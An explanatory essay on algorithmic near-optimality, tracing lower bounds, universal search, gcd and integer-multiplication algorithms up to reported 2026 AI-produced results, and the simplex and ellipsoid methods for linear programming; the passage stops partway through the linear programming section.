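# Can better algorithms still bring dramatic speed-ups when many key problems already have near-optimal ones?

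## What it means for an algorithm to be near-optimal

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list of names or finding the shortest route between two towns. A better algorithm lets the same computer do more work, and some forecasts of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on software becoming far more efficient while the hardware stays the same. A sceptic in a 2011 online exchange objected that many common problems already have algorithms close to the best possible. If so, it is unclear how better software could make computers, or AI, dramatically faster. The strength of this objection depends largely on what "close to the best possible" means, and computer scientists usually use it in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests.

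### Counting steps

An algorithm's running time is the number of basic steps it takes (such as comparing two numbers, adding them, or moving one in memory) as a function of the input size, n. Inputs of the same size may need different numbers of steps, so running time is usually given for the worst case, the largest number of steps that any input of size n can require.

A crude way to sort a list of n items is to compare every item with every other, which takes a number of steps proportional to n². Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges the two. Its running time grows as n log n, where log n is roughly the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. For a million items, n² is 10^12 and n log n is about 2 × 10^7, so a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take about seventeen minutes with the crude method and a fiftieth of a second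 with merge sort. For a billion items, the crude method would take some thirty years and merge sort half a minute.

Like this comparison, asymptotic notation ignores fixed multipliers. An algorithm runs in time O(n²) if, for some fixed number c, called the constant factor, it never takes more than c × n² steps once n is large enough. In a blog post on optimal algorithms, Sheffield gives a simple example of why theorists drop the constant factor and why users may not want to. One algorithm takes 5n² steps and another takes 5,000,000n. The second is faster on every input larger than a million, and the gap grows without limit. But someone whose inputs are always smaller than that is better off with the first.

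### Proving that nothing faster exists

An algorithm shows that a certain number of steps is enough to solve a problem. Calling it near-optimal also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can solve the problem in fewer than some number of steps.

The easiest lower bounds come from the time needed to read the input or write the output. Any algorithm for finding the largest of n numbers has to look at all of them, since a number it skipped might have been the largest, so it needs at least n steps. The product of two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) has n² entries, so computing it takes at least n² steps.

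An algorithm that sorts five items only by comparing two at a time needs at least seven comparisons to handle every starting order. The items can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 2^6 = 64 orders. At least two orders would therefore produce the same outcomes, and the algorithm would treat them alike and get one wrong. Seven comparisons can distinguish up to 128 orders, and a method that Ford and Johnson published in 1959 sorts any five items with seven.

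The same reasoning for n items gives a lower bound of about n log n − 1.44n comparisons. For a million items, the bound is 18,488,885. Merge sort needs at most 18,951,425, about 2.5% more. It is near-optimal in a strong sense, because a better way of choosing which items to compare could save very little.

Few problems have a bound this tight. The sorting proof works because it restricts the algorithm to comparisons, and without a restriction like this, lower bounds are extremely hard to prove. Lipton (2010) remarked in *Galactic Algorithms* that anyone who proved that SAT needs even n^(1 + 1/2^100) steps, where the exponent exceeds 1 by less than 10^-30, would be famous. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

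Lower bounds for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates like those in a chip, have improved slowly. Before November 2026, the known lower bounds for general circuits on problems of this sort grew only in proportion to the input size, n. That month OpenAI released a long paper on matrix multiplication, produced by one of its models. One step is an argument that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not drawn attention to this step and that specialists have yet to confirm it. Two outside researchers spotted it, and one of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, described the problem in Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) as practically a black hole for research since the early 1970s. If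 the argument holds, raising the lower bound from n to slightly more than n took half a century. The paper's main claim, part of which the proof-checking program Lean has verified, is that the exponent for matrix multiplication (the power of the matrix width at which the number of operations grows) is exactly 9/4. That would raise the lower bound on the exponent from 2, which comes from the need to write out the entries.

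People have often called an algorithm near-optimal without proof, only because nobody had found a better one. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, concludes that "common sense is an unreliable guide for hardness of computational problems", drawing on a mistake from the 1950s. The Soviet mathematician Sergey Yablonsky believed he had shown that one search problem required trying an exponential number of possibilities. Andrey Kolmogorov rejected the claim because the proof considered only a specific type of algorithm, and he pressed for real proofs that problems are as hard as they look.

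When researchers can't prove outright that a problem needs a certain number of steps, they often prove a conditional lower bound, which shows that the problem needs that many steps if an unproved assumption about another problem is true. If the assumption turns out to be false, the proof no longer supports the bound. Hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption of this kind about a logic problem, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that the hypothesis is false, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

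### What a lower bound leaves open

Even when an algorithm matches a proved lower bound up to a constant factor, a programmer can solve the problem faster by shrinking the constant, using operations the proof does not cover, exploiting inputs that are easier than the worst case, or accepting an approximate answer.

Asymptotic analysis doesn't count a constant-factor speed-up as an improvement, even though it can be large. In the comments under Lipton's post, Raphael Clifford described a test in which highly tuned code multiplied matrices 38 times faster than plain C code. He assumed that both used the same textbook method, whose running time grows as n³, and the figure excluded any gain from running on several processor cores. Such tuning packs several multiplications into one instruction and arranges the data so that the processor rarely waits for memory.

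Large constants can also make an asymptotically fast algorithm impractical. Lipton used the name "galactic algorithm", coined by his colleague Ken Regan, for a method that has excellent asymptotic behaviour but is never run, typically because it would beat other methods only on inputs larger than any that occur in practice. His examples include procedures from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graphs (networks of points and links) that test whether a graph contains a forbidden pattern. Their constants are so big that the computer scientist David Johnson said that, for any graph that would fit in the known universe, he would prefer a running time of |V|^70, where |V| is the number of points, to a constant time with one of Robertson and Seymour's constants.

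A crossover size, though, depends on the two programs being compared and the machine they run on, and it changes when either program or the machine improves. Lipton also put Volker Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices on his list. Michael Mitzenmacher objected that he had set it as homework for years and that his students' programs overtook the ordinary method at sizes in the tens. Other readers replied that the students were comparing it with three plain loops. One cited a 2010 study in which Strassen's method often gained nothing over well-tuned code until matrices passed 1,000 rows, and gained around 10% or less at several thousand. Both sides seem to have been right about their own comparison.

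A galactic algorithm can become practical as hardware improves. In 1960, Robert Gallager devised a family of error-correcting codes that were too demanding for the hardware of the time. Engineers largely ignored them for three decades but now use them widely. Lipton adds that impractical algorithms also matter because they can disprove a conjectured lower bound.

The model of computation matters because a lower bound covers only the operations it counts. A teacher can sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100 without comparing any of them. She goes through the list once, keeps a tally for each possible mark, and writes the marks out in order. That takes about two million steps, whereas merge sort needs nearly nineteen million comparisons. The lower bound for sorting is still true, but it doesn't apply to her method because she makes no comparisons.

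SAT is the standard example of a problem that is much harder in the worst case than in practice. In an interview from before the October 2026 result, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams said that people solve SAT "all the time in practice", especially to verify designs, although nobody then knew how to handle the worst inputs much faster than 2^n steps. With 100 variables, 2^n is about 10^30. The formulas that engineers write have structure that a good program can exploit, and the worst ones rarely come up. One of Lipton's commenters made a similar point about matrices, saying that the large ones used in practice are often mostly zeros or break into simpler parts, and that exploiting this saves much more work than Strassen-type algorithms do.

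Accepting an approximate answer can save even more time. A program has to read all of a million records to find the exact share that contain an error. But a random sample of 10,000 will give the share to within one percentage point about 95% of the time, and the sample need be no larger for a billion records. The lower bound based on reading the whole input therefore applies only when the answer must be exact.

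These openings do not all offer the same speed-up. A constant factor can shrink only so far, and there may be little left to gain once good programmers have tuned a routine for a given machine. The other three can change the growth rate, from n log n to n for the exam marks and from n to a fixed number for the sample, but only when the problem allows them. The sceptic is right that someone who needs exact answers on arbitrary inputs, and already has a well-tuned version of an optimal algorithm, has little left to gain.

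### Optimal but useless, and no optimum at all

An algorithm that Leonid Levin published in 1973 shows most clearly how little optimality "up to a constant factor" can be worth. It applies to any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as breaking a large number into its prime factors. Nobody has proved that there is a fast way to find the factors, but it is easy to check a proposed list by confirming that each one is prime and multiplying them together.

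Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple version. It numbers all programs and gives program 1 every second step of the computer's time, program 2 every second step of what remains, program 3 every second step of what remains after that, and so on, so the turns go 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Whenever a program stops and produces an output, the search checks it and ends if the answer is correct. Most of the programs are gibberish and some run forever, but this does no harm because none can take more than its fixed share of the time.

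Any factoring program, including the fastest possible one, appears somewhere in the list, say at position k, and takes t steps to find and check the factors. The search gives that program one step in every 2^k, so the search finishes after roughly 2^k × t steps. Since k stays the same however large the number being factored, the search is within a constant factor of the fastest possible program, even though nobody knows what that program is. By the asymptotic standard, factoring has therefore had an optimal algorithm since 1973.

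The problem is the constant factor. In Levin's own version, each extra bit in a program's length halves its share of the time. A program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, runs 2^1000 (around 10^301) times slower inside the search than on its own. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have performed fewer than 10^36 steps by now. Hutter warns that in asymptotic notation 10^42 is O(1), the same as 1.

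Hutter's own algorithm removes the enormous multiplier. It also works on problems whose answers are hard to check, because it searches through proofs as well as programs. It spends a tenth of its time listing proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit, another tenth working out which of those limits is lowest for the given input, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If a program provably solves the problem and its time limit is quick to compute, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that program, plus a fixed amount of time. That fixed amount roughly doubles with each extra bit in the length of the proof, so the algorithm is no more usable than Levin's.

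Levin himself doubts that the constants have to be so big. Human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, he argues, yet they prove hard theorems, so they must contain some fairly universal and fairly efficient way of guessing. Every wasted bit in a program doubles the time, so the constants depend heavily on how concise the programming language is. He admits that this is only a feeling, and leaves open whether there is a search algorithm that no other can beat tenfold, even on some infinite set of inputs. A little practical evidence supports him. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber gave short codes to programs made of a few powerful instructions suited to the task, which cut the slowdown enough to make the method useful. But people who already understood the task supplied the instructions, so they had done a good part of the searching beforehand.

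Levin's result guarantees an optimal algorithm, up to a constant, for every problem with quickly checkable answers. Manuel Blum had proved in 1967 that some other problems have no optimal algorithm. Sheffield explains a version of Blum's result in a follow-up post. It describes a problem for which any program can be replaced by another that takes about the square root of the time on large inputs. The new program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end.

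The proof constructs a problem that asks for a yes or no answer for each input length n. With all programs numbered as before, a rule sets the answers. It simulates the first n programs and finds those that finish early, which for program number i means within 2^(2^(n−i)) steps. It then takes the first of these that it has not already contradicted at a shorter length, and sets the answer to the opposite of that program's output. A program that keeps finishing early will eventually be contradicted, so a correct program with number i needs at least 2^(2^(n−i)) steps on long inputs. But nearly all the work in applying the rule goes into simulating the first few programs, and each of those affects the answer for at most one length. With those few facts stored in a table, a new program can skip the first k simulations and finish in about 2^(2^(n−k)) steps. Setting k to i + 1 gives the square root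 of the old running time.

Blum's theorem gives little reason to expect endless speed-ups in ordinary software. Its problem is artificial, and no general method can establish that a given table is the right one, so the faster programs exist but nobody can recognise them all. This is also why the theorem does not contradict Hutter's, which covers only programs with a proof of correctness.

It is harder to rule out that a natural problem could behave this way, but Sheffield argues that matrix multiplication does not. Hutter had considered it unsuitable for Levin's search because checking a product seemed to take as long as computing one by the best known methods. Using random numbers makes the check much faster. The check multiplies a random list of n numbers by the two original matrices in turn, multiplies the same list by the proposed product, and compares the results. This takes about n²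 steps, and a few repetitions make an undetected error very unlikely. Levin's search therefore applies, so matrix multiplication has an asymptotically best algorithm, at least among those that may use randomness.

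## Greatest common divisors and integer multiplication, from Euclid to 2026

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. It was one of the sceptic's examples in the 2011 exchange. Euclid described a fast way to find it around 300 BC, and programs still use versions of his method to put fractions in lowest terms and, in an extended form, to do some of the arithmetic behind encryption. But the example is weaker than it looks. The fastest known methods for long numbers depend on how quickly a computer can multiply, and mathematicians have twice been wrong about how fast multiplication can be.

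### Euclid's algorithm and its slowest inputs

Euclid's algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. It then does the same with the smaller number and the remainder, and goes on until a division comes out exactly. For 1071 and 462 this takes three divisions:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21

The answer is the last divisor, 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, which is 1071 minus twice 462, and any number that divides both 462 and 147 also divides 1071. So each step leaves the gcd unchanged.

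Large quotients make the numbers shrink quickly. The slowest inputs are those where every quotient is 1 except the last, which must be at least 2. Each number in the chain is then the sum of the next two, as in the Fibonacci sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Dividing 13 by 8 leaves 5, dividing 8 by 5 leaves 3, and so on, for five divisions in total. Any pair whose smaller number is below 8 needs fewer.

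In 1844 Gabriel Lamé proved that Euclid's algorithm never needs more divisions than five times the number of decimal digits in the smaller number. His proof uses the growth of the Fibonacci numbers, which increase by a factor of about 1.618 at each step and so about 11 over five steps, slightly more than one decimal digit. The pair 13 and 8 reaches the bound of five divisions, while 1071 and 462 take three divisions against a bound of 15. For numbers of a million bits, or about 301,000 digits, the bound is about 1.5 million divisions, and a typical pair takes around 584,000.

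But each division of long numbers takes many steps. Schoolbook long division takes time proportional to the length of the divisor times the length of the quotient. In Euclid's algorithm, the divisors are at most n bits long. Most quotients are only a few bits long, and because their product is at most the larger starting number, their lengths add up to a small multiple of n. The whole calculation therefore takes about n² operations on single bits.

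### Lehmer, Stein and the half-gcd

Derrick Lehmer pointed out in 1938 that the first few quotients in Euclid's algorithm depend only on the leading digits. For any two eight-digit numbers that begin 2718 and 1414, the first four quotients are 1, 1, 11 and 1, and a program can find them with four-digit arithmetic. It can also work out in advance that the four divisions replace the full numbers a and b with 12a − 23b and 25b − 13a. For 27,182,818 and 14,142,135, that gives 924,711 and 176,741, the same remainders that Euclid's algorithm produces. On a 64-bit processor, each batch of short arithmetic replaces around twenty long divisions. The running time still grows as n², but with a much smaller constant factor.

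Josef Stein published a method in 1967 that avoids division and suits binary hardware. If both numbers are even, it halves both and doubles the answer at the end. If only one is even, it halves that one, since 2 cannot be a common factor. If both are odd, it subtracts the smaller from the larger, which always leaves an even number to halve. Starting from 1071 and 462, it halves 462 to get 231. Then 1071 − 231 is 840, which halves three times to 105. Next, 231 − 105 is 126, which halves to 63, and 105 − 63 is 42, which halves to 21. Finally, 63 − 21 is 42, which halves to 21. The numbers are now equal, so the gcd is 21. Each round removes at least one bit and takes about n steps, so this method also takes about n² steps, though each step is fast.

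Donald Knuth lowered the growth rate in 1970, and Arnold Schönhage improved on his method a year later. Their algorithm, the half-gcd, extends Lehmer's idea from a word's worth of leading digits to half of all the digits. It runs Euclid's algorithm until the numbers are half their original length. It first calls itself on the leading halves and applies all the resulting quotients to the full numbers in one batch, then calls itself again to do the rest. Each batch takes a few multiplications of long numbers, so the time it takes is a small multiple of M(n), the time needed to multiply two n-bit integers. The next level down has twice as many calls on numbers half as long, which again take about M(n) in total. With about log n levels, the half-gcd takes about M(n) log n steps.

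All of the gain comes from fast multiplication. With schoolbook multiplication, the half-gcd would take about n² steps like the others.

Much mathematical software relies on the GNU Multiple Precision Arithmetic Library (GMP). GMP uses a binary method like Stein's for numbers that fit in one machine word, Lehmer's method for longer ones, and the half-gcd for numbers of a few hundred words or more.

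Cryptographic libraries also need running times that don't reveal secrets. The number of steps in Euclid's algorithm varies with the input, so an attacker who times the program may learn something about a secret key. In 2019 Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published a method that, like Stein's, examines only the lowest bits at each step, and uses a counter to decide when to swap the two numbers. It always performs the same number of steps for inputs of a given length, such as 738 for 255-bit numbers, and they proved that this is always enough. The source code in Docs.rs' *crypto-bigint 0.7.2*, a library for the programming language Rust, cites their paper for its modular inversion, along with an explanation of the version in libsecp256k1, the library that handles Bitcoin's signatures. Most pairs of numbers need fewer steps, so the method deliberately does some unnecessary work. An algorithm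 with a better growth rate would hardly help at 255 bits.

### How near is near-optimal?

For million-bit inputs, log n is about 20. If we ignore constant factors and take M(n) as n log n, schoolbook Euclid takes about 10^12 steps and the half-gcd takes about 10^6 × 20 × 20, or 4 × 10^8. The half-gcd is therefore about 2,500 times faster than schoolbook Euclid, but still 400 times slower than the lower bound of about 10^6 steps needed to read the input.

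Calling gcd algorithms near-optimal in 2011 meant ignoring factors of log n, as theorists often do, without proof that those factors were necessary. The lower bound still limits further speed-ups. Apart from gains in the constant factor, no exact method on a single processor could be more than about 400 times faster than the half-gcd at this length. The limit rises slowly, to about 900 times for a billion bits. The sceptic's example is fairly strong if "little room" means a few hundredfold on very long numbers, but much weaker if it means a few percent.

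These counts also apply only to a computer that does one thing at a time. Multiplication can be divided among many processors, and with enough of them the time grows only as log n. Euclid's algorithm is hard to divide this way because each division needs the remainder from the one before. Ravindran Kannan, Gary Miller and Larry Rudolph brought the parallel time below n in 1987, and Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich reduced it to about n / log n in 1990. For a million bits that is still some 50,000 rounds, against about 20 for multiplication. As of 2025, nobody had found a method for greatest common divisors whose number of rounds grows only as a power of log n with a reasonable number of processors, or shown that none exists. The same problem for polynomials has had fast parallel algorithms since the 1980s, because a program can restate it as a system of linear equations.

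### The n² conjecture

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, so it takes about n² steps. In the 1950s Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do better. According to Levin, practically everyone believed the conjecture when Kolmogorov put it to a seminar as a challenge. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in Moscow, heard it and found a faster method within about a week.

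An example from Scientific American shows the trick on 12 × 34. If the digits are a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4, the product is 100 × ac + 10 × (ad + bc) + bd. The schoolbook method works out all four small products (3, 4, 6 and 8). Karatsuba noticed that once ac and bd are known, one more multiplication gives the sum ad + bc. Multiplying (a + b) by (c + d) gives 3 × 7 = 21, and subtracting ac = 3 and bd = 8 leaves 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, from three multiplications and a few extra additions and subtractions.

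The trick isn't worth using on two-digit numbers, but a, b, c and d can also be the halves of long numbers. The method can then use the same trick for each of the three smaller products, and for the products inside those. A million-bit number can be halved about 20 times before it reaches single bits. Using four products at each halving leads to 4^20, or about 10^12, single-bit products, while using three leads to 3^20, or about 3 × 10^9. With three, the running time for n-bit numbers grows as n^1.585.

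Project Nayuki timed both methods in Java on an older desktop processor. Multiplying two ten-million-bit numbers took 1,079 seconds by the schoolbook method and 39 seconds by Karatsuba's, a 28-fold speed-up. The two methods were equally fast at about 3,000 bits. Given that crossover and the difference of 0.415 between their exponents, the theoretical speed-up at ten million bits is about 29-fold, close to the measured one. Better code can move the crossover. In GMP, according to the University of Waterloo's *Fast multiplication and the discrete Fourier transform*, Karatsuba's method can be faster for numbers as short as 10 machine words, or 640 bits on a 64-bit processor.

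### The n log n conjecture

Andrei Toom soon generalised the trick. When each number is cut into three pieces, his method needs five smaller products instead of the schoolbook method's nine, so the running time grows as n^1.465. Using more pieces can bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 1, but the additions and other overheads grow with the number of pieces.

In 1971 Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in on the order of n log n log log n steps. As Communications of the ACM explains, their method treats the digits of each number as the coefficients of a polynomial. It uses the fast Fourier transform to quickly compute the values of both polynomials at many points, multiplies those values point by point, and converts the results back into coefficients. This avoids multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Schönhage and Strassen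 also conjectured that the best possible algorithm would take on the order of n log n steps, slightly fewer than theirs.

The second half of that conjecture had little to support it. Martin Fürer's *Faster Integer Multiplication* (2009) describes n log n as the prevailing conjecture for more than 35 years, with a matching lower bound only "under certain restrictive conditions". In the comments under *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said he had no good intuition, but thought n log n might be the limit because the Fourier transform itself plausibly needs that many steps. He added that the answer depends on the model. People already knew how to multiply in time proportional to n on an idealised computer that does arithmetic on words of about log n bits in one step. The n log n conjecture concerned models that count operations on individual bits,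 such as Boolean circuits and multitape Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols while moving one cell at a time along several tapes.

Fürer had replaced the factor log log n with a constant raised to the power log* n, which grows far more slowly. Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. Even for n = 2^65536, it is only 5. Aaronson found such an expression "a bit nasty to be the final answer" and gave 2:1 odds that someone would remove it. Harvey and van der Hoeven removed it in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, with an algorithm they announced in 2019. The algorithm turns the multiplication into Fourier transforms in many dimensions and resamples the data so that the length in every dimension is a power of two, for which particularly fast transforms exist.

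By this point, a better growth rate no longer meant a faster program. Cook, in *How fast can you multiply really big numbers?*, notes that Schönhage and Strassen's method beats Fürer's for numbers shorter than 2^64 bits, and estimates that a billion dollars would buy enough memory for about 2^57 bits. The 2019 algorithm, discussed in *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) on Lipton's blog, is even further from practical use. Its proof covers only numbers of at least 2^(1729^12) bits, a length that itself takes more than 10^38 digits to write down. Harvey and van der Hoeven aimed to improve the growth rate and made little effort to lower that threshold. GMP uses a streamlined version of the 1971 algorithm for very long numbers, according to Communications of the ACM, and older methods, including Karatsuba's, below a few hundred thousand digits.

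According to CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*, the remaining challenge was to prove that no quicker method exists. In *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition*, Harvey and van der Hoeven (2025) gave a conditional lower bound for Turing machines. Transposing a matrix means turning its rows into columns. This involves no arithmetic, but a machine that has to move back and forth along its tapes may need many steps to move the entries. They showed how to transpose a matrix using multiplication, so if transposing an n-by-n matrix of bits takes at least about n² log n steps, then multiplying n-bit integers takes at least about n log n. In the abstract for a talk on this work, which Unger (2025) posted that October, Harvey wrote that the n log n bound "is believed to be optimal".

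### October 2026

The belief lasted less than another year. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its unreleased models. thezvi (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and that a solution took about three hours' worth of computing on average. One manuscript, *Integer multiplication below n log n*, is dated September 23. *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication* (Kayal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the manuscript's bound as O(n (log n)^(1−κ)), where κ (kappa) is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A summary quoted by thezvi called this "probably the most shocking result" of the release, because very few people would have predicted that anyone could beat n log n even slightly.

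Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied code that lets a computer check the proof for 127 of the 372 or more problems it had solved. Specialists therefore had many proofs to read. Harvey, whose record the new bound breaks, published an exposition of the multiplication algorithm on October 20, in which he discusses the bound for Boolean circuits.

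In a circuit, transposing a matrix takes no gates, because the designer just connects the wires in a different order. A circuit that multiplies in fewer than n log n gates would therefore not contradict the 2025 argument about Turing machines, which depends on the time it takes to move data along a tape. Multiplying that fast on a Turing machine would also require a faster way to transpose matrices on one.

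For circuits, the new bound conflicts with another conditional result. In 2019, Peyman Afshani, Casper Freksen, Lior Kamma and Kasper Green Larsen proved that multiplication circuits need at least about n log n gates if the network coding conjecture is true. The conjecture is that, in a network whose links work in both directions, combining messages at intermediate points can never carry more information than simply routing them. Because it was widely believed, the natural reading in 2019 was that the result supported the optimality of n log n. The new bound is instead evidence against the conjecture, since multiplication circuits below n log n would make it false.

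The new bound is only very slightly below n log n. After the release, a group of contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub worked to raise κ. The algorithm repeatedly applies a large but finite building block, and κ grows as the number of wires in the block falls. Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026), in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*, cut the number of wires from 177,284,805 to 176,906,915, which raised κ from about 4.124 × 10^-5 to 4.131 × 10^-5. They used the proof checker Lean to verify the wire count and the comparison between the two κ values, but not the multiplication theorem itself.

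With that κ, and ignoring constants, the new method saves about 0.01% of the work on million-bit numbers. It would halve the work of an n log n method only for numbers with at least about 2^(2^24,207) bits. That is far larger than even the threshold for the 2019 algorithm, which is roughly 2^(2^129) bits.

| Method | Growth of running time | Steps for million-bit inputs, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
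| Schoolbook | n² | 10^12 |
| Karatsuba, 1960 | n^1.585 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Toom, 1963, three pieces | n^1.465 | 6 × 10^8 |
| Schönhage and Strassen, 1971 | n log n log log n | 9 × 10^7 |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2019 | n log n | 2 × 10^7 |
| OpenAI, 2026, with κ = 4.13 × 10^-5 | n (log n)^(1−κ) | about 2,500 fewer than the row above |
| Reading the input | n | 10^6 |

Both conjectures about the limit of multiplication were false, but Karatsuba's refutation made programs many times faster, while OpenAI's will make no difference to GMP. At a million bits, even a perfect algorithm could be only about 20 times faster than an n log n one. This history is good evidence that unproved claims of optimality shouldn't be trusted, but much weaker evidence that disproving one will speed anything up.

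The half-gcd relies on multiplication, so its bound also falls, from about n (log n)² to n (log n)^(2−κ), in any model where both the new multiplication bound and the half-gcd analysis hold. For million-bit numbers, this removes about 50,000 of 4 × 10^8 steps.

Kayal and colleagues obtained a larger gain by changing how another procedure, the quantum Fourier transform, uses multiplication. Many quantum algorithms use this transform, including Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers. An earlier construction by Richard Cleve and John Watrous builds it from multiplication circuits and needs log q times as many gates as multiplying two q-bit numbers, where q is the number of quantum bits. Kayal and colleagues removed that extra factor, using proof ideas that came mainly from AI systems. Their exact circuit needs one additional gate, a rotation by an angle that nobody yet knows how to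 compute efficiently. At a million quantum bits, removing the factor would reduce the number of gates about 20-fold, ignoring constants, while replacing n log n multiplication with OpenAI's would save another hundredth of a percent. The half-gcd has a similar extra factor of log n, and removing it would make gcd on million-bit numbers about 20 times faster.

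## Linear programming, 1947 to 2026

Linear programming, another of the sceptic's examples, is the problem of making the best use of limited resources when costs, profits and resource use are all proportional to the amounts involved. Refineries use it to blend fuels, and airlines to assign crews. It is a better test of the sceptic's argument than greatest common divisors, because companies have paid for faster solvers for decades and researchers have kept old versions to compare with new ones.

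### From corner to corner

Suppose a bakery earns 20 euros on a tray of bread and 30 on a tray of cakes. It wants to bake x trays of bread and y trays of cakes so that 20x + 30y is as large as possible, within three limits:

- x + y ≤ 8, because each tray takes a kilo of flour and there are 8 kilos
- x + 2y ≤ 10, because bread needs one hour in the oven, cakes need two, and there are 10 hours
- x ≤ 7, because customers will not buy more than 7 trays of bread

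Neither x nor y can be negative. The plans that satisfy every limit form a five-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (7, 0), (7, 1), (6, 2) and (0, 5). Profit changes at a constant rate in any direction, so no point in the shape gives a higher profit than the best corner.

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit until no neighbour has one. His rule for choosing an edge is to increase whichever variable adds the most profit per unit. At (0, 0) that variable is the number of cakes, which can increase until it reaches the oven limit at (0, 5), where the profit is 150. The method then moves along the oven limit, replacing cakes with bread, to (6, 2), where the profit is 180. Both neighbours of that corner have lower profits, so the method stops. Starting with bread would have taken three moves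 instead of two.

Adding ten times the flour limit to ten times the oven limit gives 20x + 30y ≤ 180, which confirms that no plan can earn more than 180 euros. Every linear program that has a best solution also has multipliers like these two tens, which act as prices. At 10 euros a kilo, half a kilo of extra flour would earn the bakery another 5 euros.

With more variables, the shape has more dimensions and far too many corners to list. If each of 100 variables can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, there are 2^100 corners, or about 10^30. In practice the simplex method visits very few of them, often only two or three times the number of limits.

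### Bad inputs, and why they rarely turn up

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which Dantzig's rule visits every corner. A version with three variables maximises 100x + 10y + z, with x ≤ 1, 20x + y ≤ 100 and 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000. The allowed points form a distorted cube. The rule increases x first because x adds 100 per unit, even though x can only rise to 1. The objective climbs from 0 through 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100 and 9,900 to 10,000, passing all eight corners. Increasing z first would have reached 10,000 in one move. With n variables the rule takes 2^n − 1 moves, so with 50 variables a computer making a million moves a second would need about 36 years. Other rules handle these inputs well, but researchers have found bad inputs for most of the popular ones too.

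In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation for why such inputs cause so little trouble. Their smoothed analysis starts from any linear program and adds a small random error to every number in it. Real-world data contain errors anyway, and the bad inputs depend on a very precise arrangement of the numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that the average number of moves a version of the simplex method then needs is at most polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of limits n, and 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors.

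Their bound was about d^55 n^86 / σ^30, so making the errors 100 times smaller multiplies it by 10^60. Later work reduced this factor. For small errors, it is 10,000 in *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2017), 1,000 in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2022), and 10 in Bach and Huiberts's *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), which proves a bound of about d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) / √σ moves. Bach and Huiberts also constructed programs in which, even after the random errors, the shortest route between some pairs of corners takes about 1/√σ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. No simplex method can therefore depend much less on σ than theirs does.

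This near-optimality is proved, but only for one variable in the bound and only for methods that move from corner to corner. These papers also analyse a different version of simplex from the one in commercial software, and adding errors to every number removes the exact zeros that make up most of a real program. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) tries to get closer to practice by modelling the software as well as the data. It proves that the simplex method takes polynomial time under assumptions based on what solvers do, such as rescaling their inputs and accepting tiny violations of the limits. All this work explains a speed that users had enjoyed since the 1950s, but it did not make any solver faster.

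### Ellipsoids and interior points

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length in bits. The method encloses the region that must contain the best solution in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and checks whether the centre breaks any limit. If it does, the method cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and discards the half on the wrong side of that limit. Otherwise, it discards the half where profit is lower. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and repeats the process.

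Each new ellipsoid is only slightly smaller than the last. With 100 variables, each round removes about 0.5% of the volume, so halving it takes about 140 rounds. With 1,000 variables, it takes about 1,400. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody wrote an implementation of the ellipsoid method that performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts. Researchers replaced the method with a variant of the simplex method, which isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time but gave remarkably good results.

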